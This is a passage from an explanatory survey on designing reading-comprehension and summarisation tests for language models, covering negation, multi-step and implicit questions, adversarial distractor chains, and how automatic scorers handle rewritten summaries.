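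The same effect complicates the comparison between types of edit. Both passages in a paraphrase pair have the same answer, so a model can get the pair right while ignoring the negation. A low score on scope pairs therefore doesn't by itself show that scope is the difficulty. Ravichander and colleagues addressed this by looking only at questions that UnifiedQA-v2 3B had answered correctly for the original passage. The model was still right 91% of the time when the scope edit left the answer unchanged, but 63% of the time when the edit changed it, often because it repeated the old answer.

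### Do current models still fail on negation?

On simple statements, the weakness has shrunk and in some models disappeared. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested open models on negated true-or-false statements about which country a city is in. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3, which have not been trained as assistants, already judged them perfectly. Some other base models answered "false" almost every time, but later training fixed this.

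Negated questions still cause many errors. Yoon and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and asked them again with a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%, though stronger models have since come out. Two of the six datasets, PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds, are about invented worlds, so the model can't rely on remembered facts. On PhantomWiki, Luna repeated its answer in 61% of cases and Sonnet in 33%. On SynthWorlds, Luna did so in 68% of cases and Sonnet in 65%.

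Few people would ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", so a model may treat the "not" as a mistake and answer "Madrid", which is probably what the user wanted. That answer is wrong if the question is taken literally, but it is weak evidence that the model would misread a sentence such as "The fire did not put the ferry out of service" in an article.

Studies of small open models suggest that these models often detect a negation but respond to it too weakly. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found components that process negation correctly, but shortcuts in later layers override their effect. Switching off those shortcuts greatly improved accuracy. Yoon and colleagues found that models handle a negated question by suppressing the original answer and promoting a default alternative of the same kind, such as Paris for capitals. Models repeated the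 original answer more often when they were more confident in it.

A model can also beat the test by learning a stock answer. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on example answers to negated questions, and the share of answers that changed on new questions of the same type rose from 58% to 97%. But its score for variety of answers fell from 91 to 8, so it had mostly learned a few stock replies. When the stock reply was the answer to avoid, the model did worse than before training. A scoring rule that accepts any different answer of the right type would miss this problem. A question such as "Who no longer owned the ferry after 1964?" avoids it because the question has one answer, which the model must find in the article.

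### Negated text in search results

When a test includes a search for documents, negation can cause a wrong answer by making the search give the language model the wrong document. Abrishamchian and colleagues compared how search programs ranked an original document and its reversed version. A program that couldn't distinguish the two would rank the original higher half the time. Two dense retrievers, which compare texts by numerical representations of their meaning, ranked the original higher in 56% and 52% of pairs. BM25, an older method based on matching words, did so in 69% of pairs, and in 84% of those where the edit had changed less than 2% of the text. BM25 doesn't account for negation, so the difference presumably came from words that the edit had removed.

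Some of the misleading documents that Won and colleagues added to search results keep the answer's exact words but negate the statement, as in "Burj Khalifa is not the tallest building in the world." A model that looks for a building's name near the words "tallest building" will still find one. Another document in the same results contains the original statement, so the item tests contradiction as well as negation, and the expected response is again to abstain. A model without special training gave 370 answers to their medical questions, and 323 were wrong. These figures also cover questions with missing evidence and other kinds of misleading text, so they don't show how many errors came from negation.

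## What do multi-step and implicit questions test?

A multi-step question requires the reader to combine two or more facts from the article. An implicit question describes something without naming it, so the reader first has to work out what the description refers to.

"In what month and year did the Oster ferry return to service after the fire?" is a multi-step question. The answer, June 1959, isn't in the article, so the reader has to work it out from the date of the fire, April 1958, and the ferry's return fourteen months later. "When did a fire stop the vessel that the council later bought?" is an implicit question. The answer is still April 1958, but the reader has to recognise the vessel as the Oster ferry. Many questions are both, because two facts are usually joined by replacing the thing they share with a description.

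### Joining two facts

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) builds a test of about 25,000 multi-step questions from simpler ones. Two questions can be combined if the answer to the first is a named entity that appears in the second. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

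Crowdworkers wrote the combined questions for MuSiQue, but a language model can do the same job. Suppose a second article contains the sentence "The Dunn family opened the Selby boatyard in 1922." The rewriter would then go through these steps:

1. It picks two facts that share an element, here the Dunn family.
2. It writes a question about each: "From whom did the council buy the Oster ferry?" and "When did the Dunn family open the Selby boatyard?"
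3. It replaces the shared name in the second question with a description taken from the first: "When did the family that sold the Oster ferry open the Selby boatyard?"
4. It works out the answer, 1922, and records which two sentences support it.

The shared element can also be a quantity. In the question about the ferry's return, it is the date of the fire. One fact gives that date, and the other gives a length of time counted from it.

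If the rewriter leaves the name that links the two steps in the question, the model can skip the first step. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) therefore has GPT-4o ask about the continent of Louis Joseph's country of citizenship "without mentioning France". Some questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA, another multi-step test, hide the link further by merging two relations into one, as *ConRAG* (2026) explains. For example, a question may ask for someone's paternal grandfather rather than their father's father, without mentioning the father.

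The rewriter can also combine facts that don't establish an answer. The article says that the council bought the ferry from the Dunn family in 1964, but not when the Dunns acquired it. If the rewriter asks the two-step question "Who owned the ferry at the time of the fire?", it might well give "the Dunn family" as the answer, but they could have acquired the ferry in 1960, after the fire. The same gap affects any question about who owned the ferry before the sale. For the question to be valid, the article would have to say something like "the Dunn family, who had run it since 1931".

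Each simple question added to a multi-step question also raises the chance of a fault. In SQuAD, one of the sources for MuSiQue, Rajpurkar and colleagues disputed the answer to 6.1% of the questions they checked. At that rate, if faults were independent, a question built from four simple ones would have a 22% chance of containing at least one fault. Trivedi and colleagues reduced the risk by discarding simple questions that none of five models could answer.

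In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) removed seven defective questions from a sample of 80 MuSiQue questions. One was "Who is the child of Mahmoud Mirza's father?" The answer key gives Ahmad Shah Qajar, but all nine models answered Mahmoud Mirza, who is also a child of his father. Another asked which county borders Bancroft's county, although several do. The researchers inspected only questions that at most two of the nine models answered correctly, so they may have missed other faults.

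### Two clauses, one step

A question can look complicated but need only one fact to answer. "Who bought the ferry that a fire put out of service?" has two clauses, but the article mentions only one buyer, so a reader can answer it without knowing about the fire.

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, showed that questions in HotpotQA can often be answered without the intended multi-step reasoning. Each question in that dataset comes with two paragraphs that are supposed to be necessary and eight others. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve protects. A model is meant to find that the reserve protects bonobos, then look up their former name. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, and it gives the former name, "pygmy chimpanzee", so a model can answer without using the paragraph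 about the reserve.

Min and colleagues built a model that read each paragraph separately, so it could not connect information across paragraphs. It scored 67 F1, within three points of the best published system. People could also often answer without both necessary paragraphs. On 200 questions of the type that links two paragraphs through a shared entity, they scored 87 F1 with all ten paragraphs and 82 F1 when one of the two necessary paragraphs was missing.

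The researchers then sorted 100 of these linked questions by hand:

| What the question needed | Share |
|---|---|
| Both steps | 27% |
| One step, because the other paragraphs offered no competing answer | 35% |
| One step, because part of the question was redundant | 26% |
| One step, because a single sentence held everything | 8% |
| Unclear, because the gold answer was wrong or ambiguous | 4% |

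The second row depends on the surrounding text, so better distractors can fix those questions, but they can't fix the questions in the third row. If a company has only one founder, the reader doesn't need to know that the founder was also "the father of modern American shipbuilding", however much text is added.

Comparison questions are harder to answer with a shortcut. A reader needs both birth dates to say whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first, and the single-paragraph model did little better than chance on such questions.

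Shortcuts matter more as the number of steps grows. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete every step of a four-step question only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If it can guess the final answer from its type alone 70% of the time, it will score higher by skipping the first three steps than by doing them.

### Removing each fact in turn

The direct test for a shortcut is to remove one supporting fact at a time and ask the question again. The question about when the ferry returned needs both "in April 1958" and "fourteen months later", because nobody can work out the date if either is missing. The question about the buyer fails the test, because the answer is still "the council" after the sentence about the fire is removed.

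Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, measured how much of a model's score depends on connecting facts. For a question with two supporting facts, the model answers once without the first fact and once without the second. If the more confident of the two answers is correct, the model could have succeeded without connecting the facts. XLNet, a leading model at the time, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 points of that required connecting the facts.

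MuSiQue also checks the question itself by blanking out the linking name, as in "Who succeeded ___?", and discarding the pair if a model can still find the answer in the paragraphs. Only 26.5% of the second-step questions passed.

Tao and colleagues applied the removal test to three models from 2026 (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max). For questions that a model answered correctly with the full text, they measured how often removing a supporting fact made it fail. The average failure rate was 27.4% on MuSiQue, 17.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 16.6% on HotpotQA. Removing a similar amount of other text hardly changed accuracy.

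So in most cases these models could answer without a fact that the test makers considered necessary. They may still have used the fact when it was provided. The questions are about real people and places, and the prompt told the models to output only an answer, with no option to abstain, so a model that was missing a fact may well have supplied it from memory.

A test maker should therefore also ask each question without the article. If the model still answers correctly, the test maker should replace the real names with invented ones. If the model fails without the article but answers correctly when only one fact is removed from it, the remaining text reveals the answer, and the item needs a better competing answer or a different question.

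Asking each step separately is also useful. *Omanic* (2026) supplies 967 four-step questions with the intermediate answers for this purpose. In an older example, Llama-2-13B answered both halves of a question correctly but failed the whole in 25% of cases, which suggests trouble combining facts. In 11%, it answered the whole correctly despite failing at least one half, which suggests a shortcut.

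### False chains of reasoning

Those Llama figures come from Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, who also found a way to supply the missing competition. Instead of a single distracting sentence, they added a second chain of facts that leads to a wrong answer. One HotpotQA question asks how many people fit in the arena where an ice hockey team, the Lewiston Maineiacs, played its home games. The method has four steps:

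1. **Split the question.** The first sub-question asks for the arena, and the second asks how many people it seats. Human annotators had already done this part.
2. **Alter a detail.** A program finds a word that modifies something in a sub-question and replaces it. Here "home games" becomes "playoff games".
3. **Hide the link.** The program blanks out the arena's name in the second sub-question.
4. **Write the false chain.** GPT-4 invents an answer to the altered sub-question, the Maple Leaf Arena, and writes a paragraph about the team's playoff games there. It puts the invented name into the second sub-question, invents a capacity of 4,500 and writes another paragraph.

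The target model gets the original question. The new paragraphs replace irrelevant ones, so the text does not get longer. The table gives F1 scores with two and with four false paragraphs, each next to the score on the same questions without them.

| Model | Before | With two | Before | With four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.1 | 79.9 | 91.1 | 77.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.6 | 56.0 | 78.5 | 43.1 |
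| Llama-2-70B | 66.1 | 53.9 | 72.7 | 51.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 67.9 | 50.1 | 68.7 | 43.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 47.6 | 36.5 | 40.9 | 26.1 |

GPT-4 took only 250 questions of one type, so its scores are not directly comparable with the others.

An older attack, which added paragraphs that shared words with the question but did not form a chain, had no effect on the Llama and Mixtral models. But linking the paragraphs explains only part of the difference. When Bhuiya and colleagues mixed false paragraphs from different chains, Llama-2-70B still lost 12.8 points, compared with 15.6 for complete chains, and GPT-3.5 lost slightly more than it did with complete chains.

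Some of the items may also be unfair. Playoff games can be home games, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the Maineiacs had two home arenas. Bhuiya and colleagues looked for contradictions in 232 items and discarded 13. They then gave 49 other questions to five people, who saw only the relevant lines and chose from four or five options. The participants averaged 70.6%, and at least one of them was right on 95.9% of the questions. These results are weak support for Bhuiya and colleagues' conclusion that the false paragraphs do not affect people. The average is low for such a simplified task, and nobody answered the same questions without the false paragraphs.

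### Do reasoning models still fail?

Tao and colleagues' three models still answered most of the 2024 items correctly with the false chains in place, scoring between 86.7% and 88.3% on a sample of 300. But the false chains made the supporting facts more important. Removing a supporting fact made the models fail 48.9% of the time, about three times the rate on ordinary HotpotQA questions.

REALHOP, their own method, goes further by giving the people and things in the question invented names, splitting some facts into two sentences that the reader has to combine, and adding a competing chain of facts for every step. In one example, Evan Hale's son wrote *Winter Letters*, now in the Harbor Museum, while his nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, now in the West Museum. If the question asks where the son's manuscript is, the answer is the Harbor Museum, but a model that only looks for a museum will find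 two.

On the 73 MuSiQue questions left after faulty ones were removed, the average score of six earlier models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, fell from 65.5% to 19.5%. The average for the three 2026 models fell from 94.9% to 82.8%. New names and split facts alone lowered the newer models' average by only 1.9 points, so most of their loss came from the competing chains. Part of the gap between the generations may come from the prompt, which told models to output only the answer. This stops a model such as GPT-4o from writing out the steps, while a reasoning model can still work through them before answering. But DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, also fell, from 84.9% to 37.0%.

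On the full set of 790 rewritten questions, the newer models scored between 68.5% and 83.5%, and removing a supporting fact now made them fail 94.4% of the time. About two thirds of their wrong answers exactly matched the end of a competing chain. Human reviewers accepted 98 of 100 sampled items, so broken items explain few of these errors.

Long texts are much harder. Tao and colleagues hid similar chains in documents of about 11,000 to 575,000 tokens and tested 16 models on 216 questions. Claude Opus 5 averaged 82.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol 64.5%, and the lowest score was 26.1%. Gemini 3.6 Flash averaged 41.2%, compared with 83.5% on the shorter texts. The questions differ, but the size of that gap suggests that finding the facts is a large part of the problem.

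In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) tested models from 2025 and earlier with a similar design. They had a language model rewrite the supporting paragraphs with invented names, then add a false chain branching off at each step. Gemini 2.5 Pro's exact match score fell from 59.1 to 50.9 with the invented names and to 47.7 with the false chains. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 54.9 to 40.3 overall.

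Yun and colleagues attribute the first drop to models having difficulty overriding memorised facts. The rewriting could also have introduced mistakes, and they report no human check of the finished items. Scores also fall as questions gain steps, but a two-step question has two false chains and a four-step question has four, so the extra steps may not be the only cause.

A system that searches for its own documents can compound an early mistake by basing later searches on it. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026), models answering multi-step chemistry questions sometimes settled on a similar but wrong group of compounds and kept searching for more about it. GPT-5 did this least often, on 11.1% of questions.

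### Describing instead of naming

Ghosh, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *ObfusQAte*, tested implicit questions on trivia, with no article to read. Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote each question in three ways, and seven students corrected the results. For "Who invented the telephone?", the versions work like this:

- **Indirect names** replace the telephone with a description, "the ability to converse audibly across long distances".
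- **Added rivals** keep the description and mention other candidates, such as Thomas Edison and Nikola Tesla.
- **Surplus facts** surround the description with details about the period and other inventions.

The average question grew from 12 tokens to 42, 62 and 116. The table gives the percentage of exact matches when models were prompted to work step by step. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, the two reasoning models, answered only 100 samples.

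| Model | Original | Indirect names | Added rivals | Surplus facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84 | 56 | 32 | 39 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 82 | 59 | 41 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79 | 51 | 34 | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 | 54 | 38 | 39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75 | 41 | 30 | 36 |
| o3-mini | 72 | 45 | 37 | 37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62 | 37 | 26 | 30 |

Ghosh and colleagues take the drops in score as evidence that models struggle with indirect language, but several of their printed examples are broken even after the students' corrections. One version of "Who wrote *Gentlemen Prefer Blondes*?" describes Anita Loos as a contemporary of the author, although she is the gold answer. A version of "What is the capital of Australia?" asks whether the capital has more people than another city, but the gold answer is still "Canberra". A third item asks for the first name of the actor who played John McClane.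 The model o3-mini answered "Bruce", which is what the question literally asks for, but the answer key has his birth name, Walter.

The instructions make such faults more likely. The prompt for the version with surplus facts calls for "incorrect facts that might seem plausible". A model that detects a false clue may reasonably look for a different answer. Exact-match scoring also marks a correct name as wrong if the answer includes a few extra words. The scores therefore can't show how much of the fall comes from indirect wording.

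### Reasoning, knowledge or a puzzle?

Even a valid implicit question can test different things. These three questions about the Oster ferry all have the answer "It returned to service":

- "What happened to the ferry in June 1959?" needs only the article and some arithmetic.
- "What happened to the ferry in the year Alaska became a US state?" also needs a fact from outside the article.
- "What happened to the ferry in the year whose digits add up to 24?" adds a number puzzle.

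If a model answers only the first question correctly, it probably understood the article. Asking it when Alaska became a state would show whether it lacked the outside fact needed for the second. Adding that fact to the article would make the second question a test of reading again.

Much of the recent work on indirect wording is for systems that can search the web, and looking up obscure descriptions is part of their task. *DeepResearch-9K* (2026) has three levels of difficulty. The easiest replaces Beijing with "the capital of China", the next uses descriptions such as "the mathematician who won the first Fields Medal", and the hardest removes every name and nests the descriptions inside one another. In a reading test without search, the same rewrites would largely measure what the model remembers.

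Making a description vaguer can also leave a question with more than one answer. *FORT-Searcher* (2026) replaces exact values with broader ones that are still true, so that 1863 becomes "the second half of the nineteenth century", and relies on the combined clues to identify one answer. In the ferry example, "the late 1950s" would cover both the fire and the return. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) therefore checks that a reworded question still has a single answer and that a model can't simply recall it.

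In the most extreme cases, interpreting the indirect wording is the whole task. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) rewrites "A is the brother of B" as "A is the sister-in-law's husband of B" and treats the two as equivalent. But a sister-in-law can also be the sister of B's spouse, and her husband need not be B's brother, so a model whose answer notes this has interpreted the sentence more accurately than the rewriter did.

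## How can rewritten articles test summaries, which have no single correct answer?

Many summarisation tests compare a model's summary with one good summary that someone wrote in advance, called the reference. When a rewriter changes the article, the reference may leave out something important or contain a claim that the article no longer supports.

Suppose the rewriter adds a distractor and a contradictory date to the ferry article:

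> The Oster ferry began running in 1931. A fire in April 1958 put it out of service, and it returned fourteen months later. In 1964 the council bought it from the Dunn family. A flood in May 1949 put the Selby ferry out of service. The fire that stopped the Oster ferry broke out in June 1957.

The old reference summary is "The Oster ferry opened in 1931, closed for fourteen months after a fire in 1958 and passed to the council in 1964." It dates the fire to 1958, but the rewritten article no longer establishes when the fire happened. A model that has memorised this reference and repeats it will still get a perfect score if the scoring is based on shared words.

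### A key with four lists

Instead of a reference summary, the test maker can write a key with four lists: facts that must appear, claims that the summary must not make, conflicts that it must report, and details that it may drop. Here are two summaries to score with such a key:

- **Summary A** is the old reference, word for word.
- **Summary B** is "A fire closed the Oster ferry for fourteen months. The article gives two dates for the fire, April 1958 and June 1957. In 1964 the council bought the ferry."

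| List | Entry for the ferry article | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must appear | A fire put the Oster ferry out of service for fourteen months | Present | Present |
| Must appear | The council acquired the ferry in 1964 | Present | Present |
| Must not claim | A single date for the fire, or any date for the ferry's return | Fails (1958) | Passes |
| Must not claim | A flood stopped the Oster ferry, or it closed in 1949 | Passes | Passes |
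| Must report | The article dates the fire to both April 1958 and June 1957 | Fails | Passes |
| May drop | The opening in 1931, the Dunn family, the Selby ferry | Keeps 1931 | Drops all three |

Summary B passes every line, but its F1 for words shared with the old reference is only 0.57, while summary A's is 1. Both scores ignore "a", "an" and "the". If "flood" replaced "fire" in summary A, the summary would attribute the Selby ferry's accident to the Oster ferry but still score 0.95.

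Summary A fails two lines because of one date, but another summary could fail only one of them. A summary that leaves out the date of the fire makes no false claim, so it fails only the line about the conflict. Failing a one-sentence summary for that omission would be harsh, so the instruction should ask for the date of the fire. It should also set a word limit, because otherwise a model could include every required fact by copying the article.

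The rewriter can draft the entries about the distractor and the conflict, since it wrote both. Further entries for the second list can come from the checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, which includes a question about invented causes, such as "The council bought the ferry because of the fire."

### Paraphrasing the important sentences

The simplest rewrite for a summarisation test changes an article's wording but keeps all its facts. *Assessing LLMs for Zero-shot Abstractive Summarization Through the Lens of Relevance Paraphrasing* (Askari, Chhabra and colleagues, 2024) applied this to the sentences that matter most for the summary. For each sentence of the reference summary, a program found the article sentence with the most similar vocabulary, giving rare words more weight. Llama 2 13B then paraphrased only those article sentences.

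Four models summarised the original and paraphrased articles from four datasets. The table shows the percentage change in two scores, ROUGE-2 and BERTScore. ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words that a summary shares with the reference. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so it gives credit for similar meanings.

| Dataset | Llama 2 13B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly v2 7B | Mistral 7B |
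|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | −21 / −0.3 | −24 / −0.7 | −32 / −5.8 | −28 / −0.5 |
| XSum (BBC news) | −8 / −0.1 | +13 / +0.3 | −4 / −0.5 | −14 / +0.0 |
| News | −28 / −0.1 | −37 / −0.7 | −50 / −7.1 | −19 / +0.5 |
| Reddit posts | −13 / −0.1 | −24 / −0.8 | −13 / −18.8 | −14 / +2.1 |

Askari and colleagues conclude that language models are not consistent summarisers. They also found that the models drew on different sentences after the articles were paraphrased. But ROUGE would fall even if a model included the same facts, because a summary that uses the new wording shares fewer words with a reference written from the old one. In one example, "none developed the deadly virus" became "none of them contracted the fatal infection". BERTScore hardly changed except for Dolly, a weak model, but it is also fairly insensitive to small factual errors.

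Two controls rule out some other explanations. Giving a model the same article twice changed ROUGE-2 by less than 4%. On CNN/Daily Mail, paraphrasing the important sentences lowered Llama 2's ROUGE-2 by 20%, while paraphrasing the same number of other sentences lowered it by 4%. However, the program had picked the important sentences because they shared words with the reference, so paraphrasing them was bound to lower the score more.

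Ratings by 22 students are better evidence, and they show a smaller effect. The average score for choosing important content fell from 3.3 to 3.1 out of 5 across the eight combinations of model and dataset that the students rated, though it rose in three of them. The clearest falls were for GPT-3.5, but Askari and colleagues collected its summaries of the original articles in September 2023 and of the rewritten ones in December, and OpenAI may have updated the model in between.

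Some paraphrases also changed the facts. One Reddit user wrote "this was five years ago ( im 18 now )", and the paraphrase made the writer 18 at the time of the story. This is one of the worst cases by BERTScore, but it shows that even a plain paraphrase needs checking before the old key can apply.

### Faithful to the article or true of the world?

A summary can be true and still misreport the article. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student essay that calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period. If a teacher asks a model for a summary and it writes that Confucius was a Chinese philosopher, the summary is true but hides the student's mistake.

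To measure how often this happens, Li and colleagues altered names, places and other entities in 1,000 Wikipedia texts. One method adds random noise to the numerical representation of an entity and picks the nearest word. In the other, GPT-4o chooses a replacement of the same type, such as Isaac Newton for Albert Einstein. A program then checks whether the summary contains the altered entity, the original, both or neither.

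Most entities don't appear in the summary in either form (about 80% for GPT-4.1), which makes the rate of corrections look low. The table therefore also gives corrections as a share of the entities the summary did mention, calculated from the published rates. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Noise: corrected | Noise: share of those mentioned | GPT-4o's choice: corrected | GPT-4o's choice: share of those mentioned |
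|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.7 | 41 | 3.5 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.9 | 33 | 2.5 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 32 | 2.1 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8 | 20 | 1.9 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.8 | 19 | 1.5 | 8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.9 | 6 | 1.5 | 5 |

Within a family, larger models usually made more corrections, presumably because they have learned more facts. The noise method always produces a single word, even when the original name had several, so models may have corrected some of its replacements because they looked like typing errors. GPT-4o's replacements were more natural and led to fewer corrections.

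Omissions also exaggerate the effect of position. With the noise method, GPT-4o corrected 11.8% of the entities in the first quarter of a text and 1.0% of those in the last quarter. Of the entities it mentioned, it corrected 41% in the first quarter and 21% in the last.

Some of these corrections may have come from the article itself. Li and colleagues' description suggests that they changed only the first mention of a name, so the original could still appear further down. When they excluded names that occurred more than once, the rate for GPT-4o's replacements in the first quarter fell from 4.4% to 1.7%. Part of that fall comes from more omissions, but a test maker should still change every mention.

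Telling GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to use only the given text roughly halved their correction rate with the noise method. The models could evidently follow the article more closely than they did by default.

An article with an altered fact tests whether a model's summary follows the article when it conflicts with what the model learned in training. This works only if the model has learned about the subject. Changing the date of the Oster fire would test only reading, since no model has learned another date for it. The answer key should require the article's version and forbid correcting the fact without saying so. It should also allow a summary that reports the article's claim and adds that it appears to be wrong, which is often the most useful reply.

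The fact-checker must use the article as its standard too. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of standard can matter. It compares human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on material that included very long documents and sets of documents. Depending on the model, human raters ranked the human summary above the model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons, mainly because it was more informative and more faithful.

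One of the five datasets asks for accessible summaries of scientific papers, and writers may explain technical terms. The human summaries in this dataset scored below the models' average when the checker used only the source, but their scores recovered when it used outside knowledge. Using outside knowledge is reasonable for that task, but for the essay on Confucius it would give a higher score to the summary that hides the mistake.

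### Do scores change when the meaning doesn't?

A program or model that scores summaries should give the same score to two summaries that make the same claims. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested this on six automatic metrics that compare a summary with its source. GPT-4o rewrote each of 711 human-written summaries in seven ways that were supposed to keep it accurate. The summaries covered science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and computer science papers.

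Scores moved most on the court judgments. The table gives the average scores there, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Metric | Original | Synonyms | Condensed | Simplified | Paraphrased | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
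| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

MiniCheck and UniEval were stable under rewording, while AlignScore fell by 0.14 when GPT-4o paraphrased the summary. That drop is enough to reverse the ranking of two models that make the same claims in different styles.

Many of the negated summaries were probably false, so the last column may overstate what looks like the most serious failure. Mujahid and colleagues conclude that even MiniCheck and UniEval, which they consider relatively robust, struggle with logically equivalent negation. But in their printed example, the claim that certain neural solvers "learn from observations of fluid dynamics" becomes the claim that they "do not learn from observations of fluid dynamics". A separate model flagged between 54% and 68% of the negated sentences as contradicting the original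 summary, compared with about 5% at most for any other rewrite.

Mujahid and colleagues expected many sentences to be flagged, because the check judges each sentence separately and a summary could still keep its overall meaning, though the printed example does not. For the court judgments, 56% of sentences were flagged. If MiniCheck had given those sentences zero and left the others unchanged, its average would have been 0.37, close to the actual 0.40. The large drop in MiniCheck's score may therefore show that it was working.

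The seventh rewrite copied an unrelated sentence from the source into the summary. This raised SummaC-Conv's score on the court judgments from 0.33 to 0.42, because a copied sentence always matches the source. Such a metric can't check whether a summary includes the right facts, so the answer key also needs its list of required facts.

### Do scorers notice a wrong fact?

The opposite test puts an error into a summary and checks whether the scorer detects it. The article stays the same, so this tests the scorer and not the model that writes summaries. Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023), in *SUMMEDITS*, produced 6,348 such cases in three steps:

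1. A person confirms that a summary is accurate and well written.
2. GPT-3.5 Turbo produces many slightly edited versions. Some only swap in a synonym, while others change a fact.
3. The same person labels each version as consistent with the document, inconsistent or borderline. Borderline versions are left out.

The third step is quick because the person has already read the document and only has to judge the edit. Without the borderline cases, agreement between annotators was 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The test cost about $3,000, and Laban and colleagues estimate that older methods cost twenty times as much.

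The documents cover ten areas, from news and US bills to Shakespeare. GPT-4 scored 82.4% and people about 90.9%, while guessing would score 50%. Inserted negations were the easiest errors to detect, and GPT-4 scored 92.7% on those, compared with 82.2% on changed names and phrases. Many summaries contained several errors, which also made detection easier.

Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024), in *SummExecEdit*, made the errors subtler. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus replaced one stretch of a summary and explained the resulting error. A filter then removed edits that changed a date or number or swapped a word for its opposite. The test combined the remaining 2,121 edits with a similar number of consistent summaries.

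The target model had to detect the error and explain it. In results revised in May 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best detection accuracy, at 73.7%, while Claude 3 Opus had the best joint score on the summaries with errors, at 0.49 out of 1. Many models that correctly rejected a summary identified the wrong part as the error. Among 350 faulty explanations, 45% concerned something unrelated to the error. A yes-or-no verdict therefore gives a scorer credit for lucky guesses, so it is better to have the scorer name the line of the key that a summary fails.

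Some of the subtle errors are debatable. In one example, the original summary calls Coriolanus "an enemy to the people and his country", and the edited one calls him "a traitor", which counts as a factual error in the answer key. In a trial before the main test, human annotators found that 6% to 8% of the otherwise well-controlled edits by these two models were consistent with the document. The filter also removed the kinds of error that are easiest to verify, so the scores are low partly because the remaining errors require harder judgements about meaning.

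*InFi-Check* (2026) includes subtle changes that are easier to defend as errors. One turns a prediction into a fact by changing "should still reach" to "reached" in a statement about film revenue of $9 billion. Another swaps two numbers, so that a shooting kills 10 teachers and 2 students instead of 2 teachers and 10 students.

Models that score summaries make two mistakes that matter for rewritten articles. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four large models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 405B, could list every unsupported claim in a summary. The best reached an F1 of 0.67. The models often accepted claims that were true but absent from the source, so they would probably miss cases where a summary of an altered article changes a fact back to the true one. They also reported missing details as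 errors, although they were told to check only what the summary contained. The key's fourth list, which gives details a summary may leave out, guards against this second mistake.

Human labels can also be wrong. Peisakhovsky and colleagues used a model to suggest where to look for errors in 500 summaries labelled as consistent in an earlier dataset, and found errors in 128 of them.

### Summarising sources that disagree

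Newer tests measure how models summarise sources that already conflict. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes about 3,000 summarisation items. In some, the sources give different positions on a political or social question. In others, they describe different people or things with the same name, or give answers at different levels of detail.

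A good summary should represent all the sources, so Yang and colleagues measure how evenly it draws on them. A small language model estimates how probable the summary is with and without each source, for every combination of the other sources. The more a source raises the probability, the larger its share of the summary. The balance score is 0 when all the shares are equal and 100 when one source accounts for the whole summary.

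GPT-5 scored between 20 and 30 on the three kinds of conflict, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 23 and 31. A summary can be one-sided even if it invents nothing. On the items with opposing views, the sources supported 92.5% of gpt-oss-20b's claims, but its balance score was 34.5. The models also favoured whichever source came first. When the sources were about different things with the same name, the first accounted for 69% of Llama 3.1 8B's summaries, although each item had about three sources. A test maker who adds a contradictory date should therefore put it before the original date in half the items and after it in the rest.

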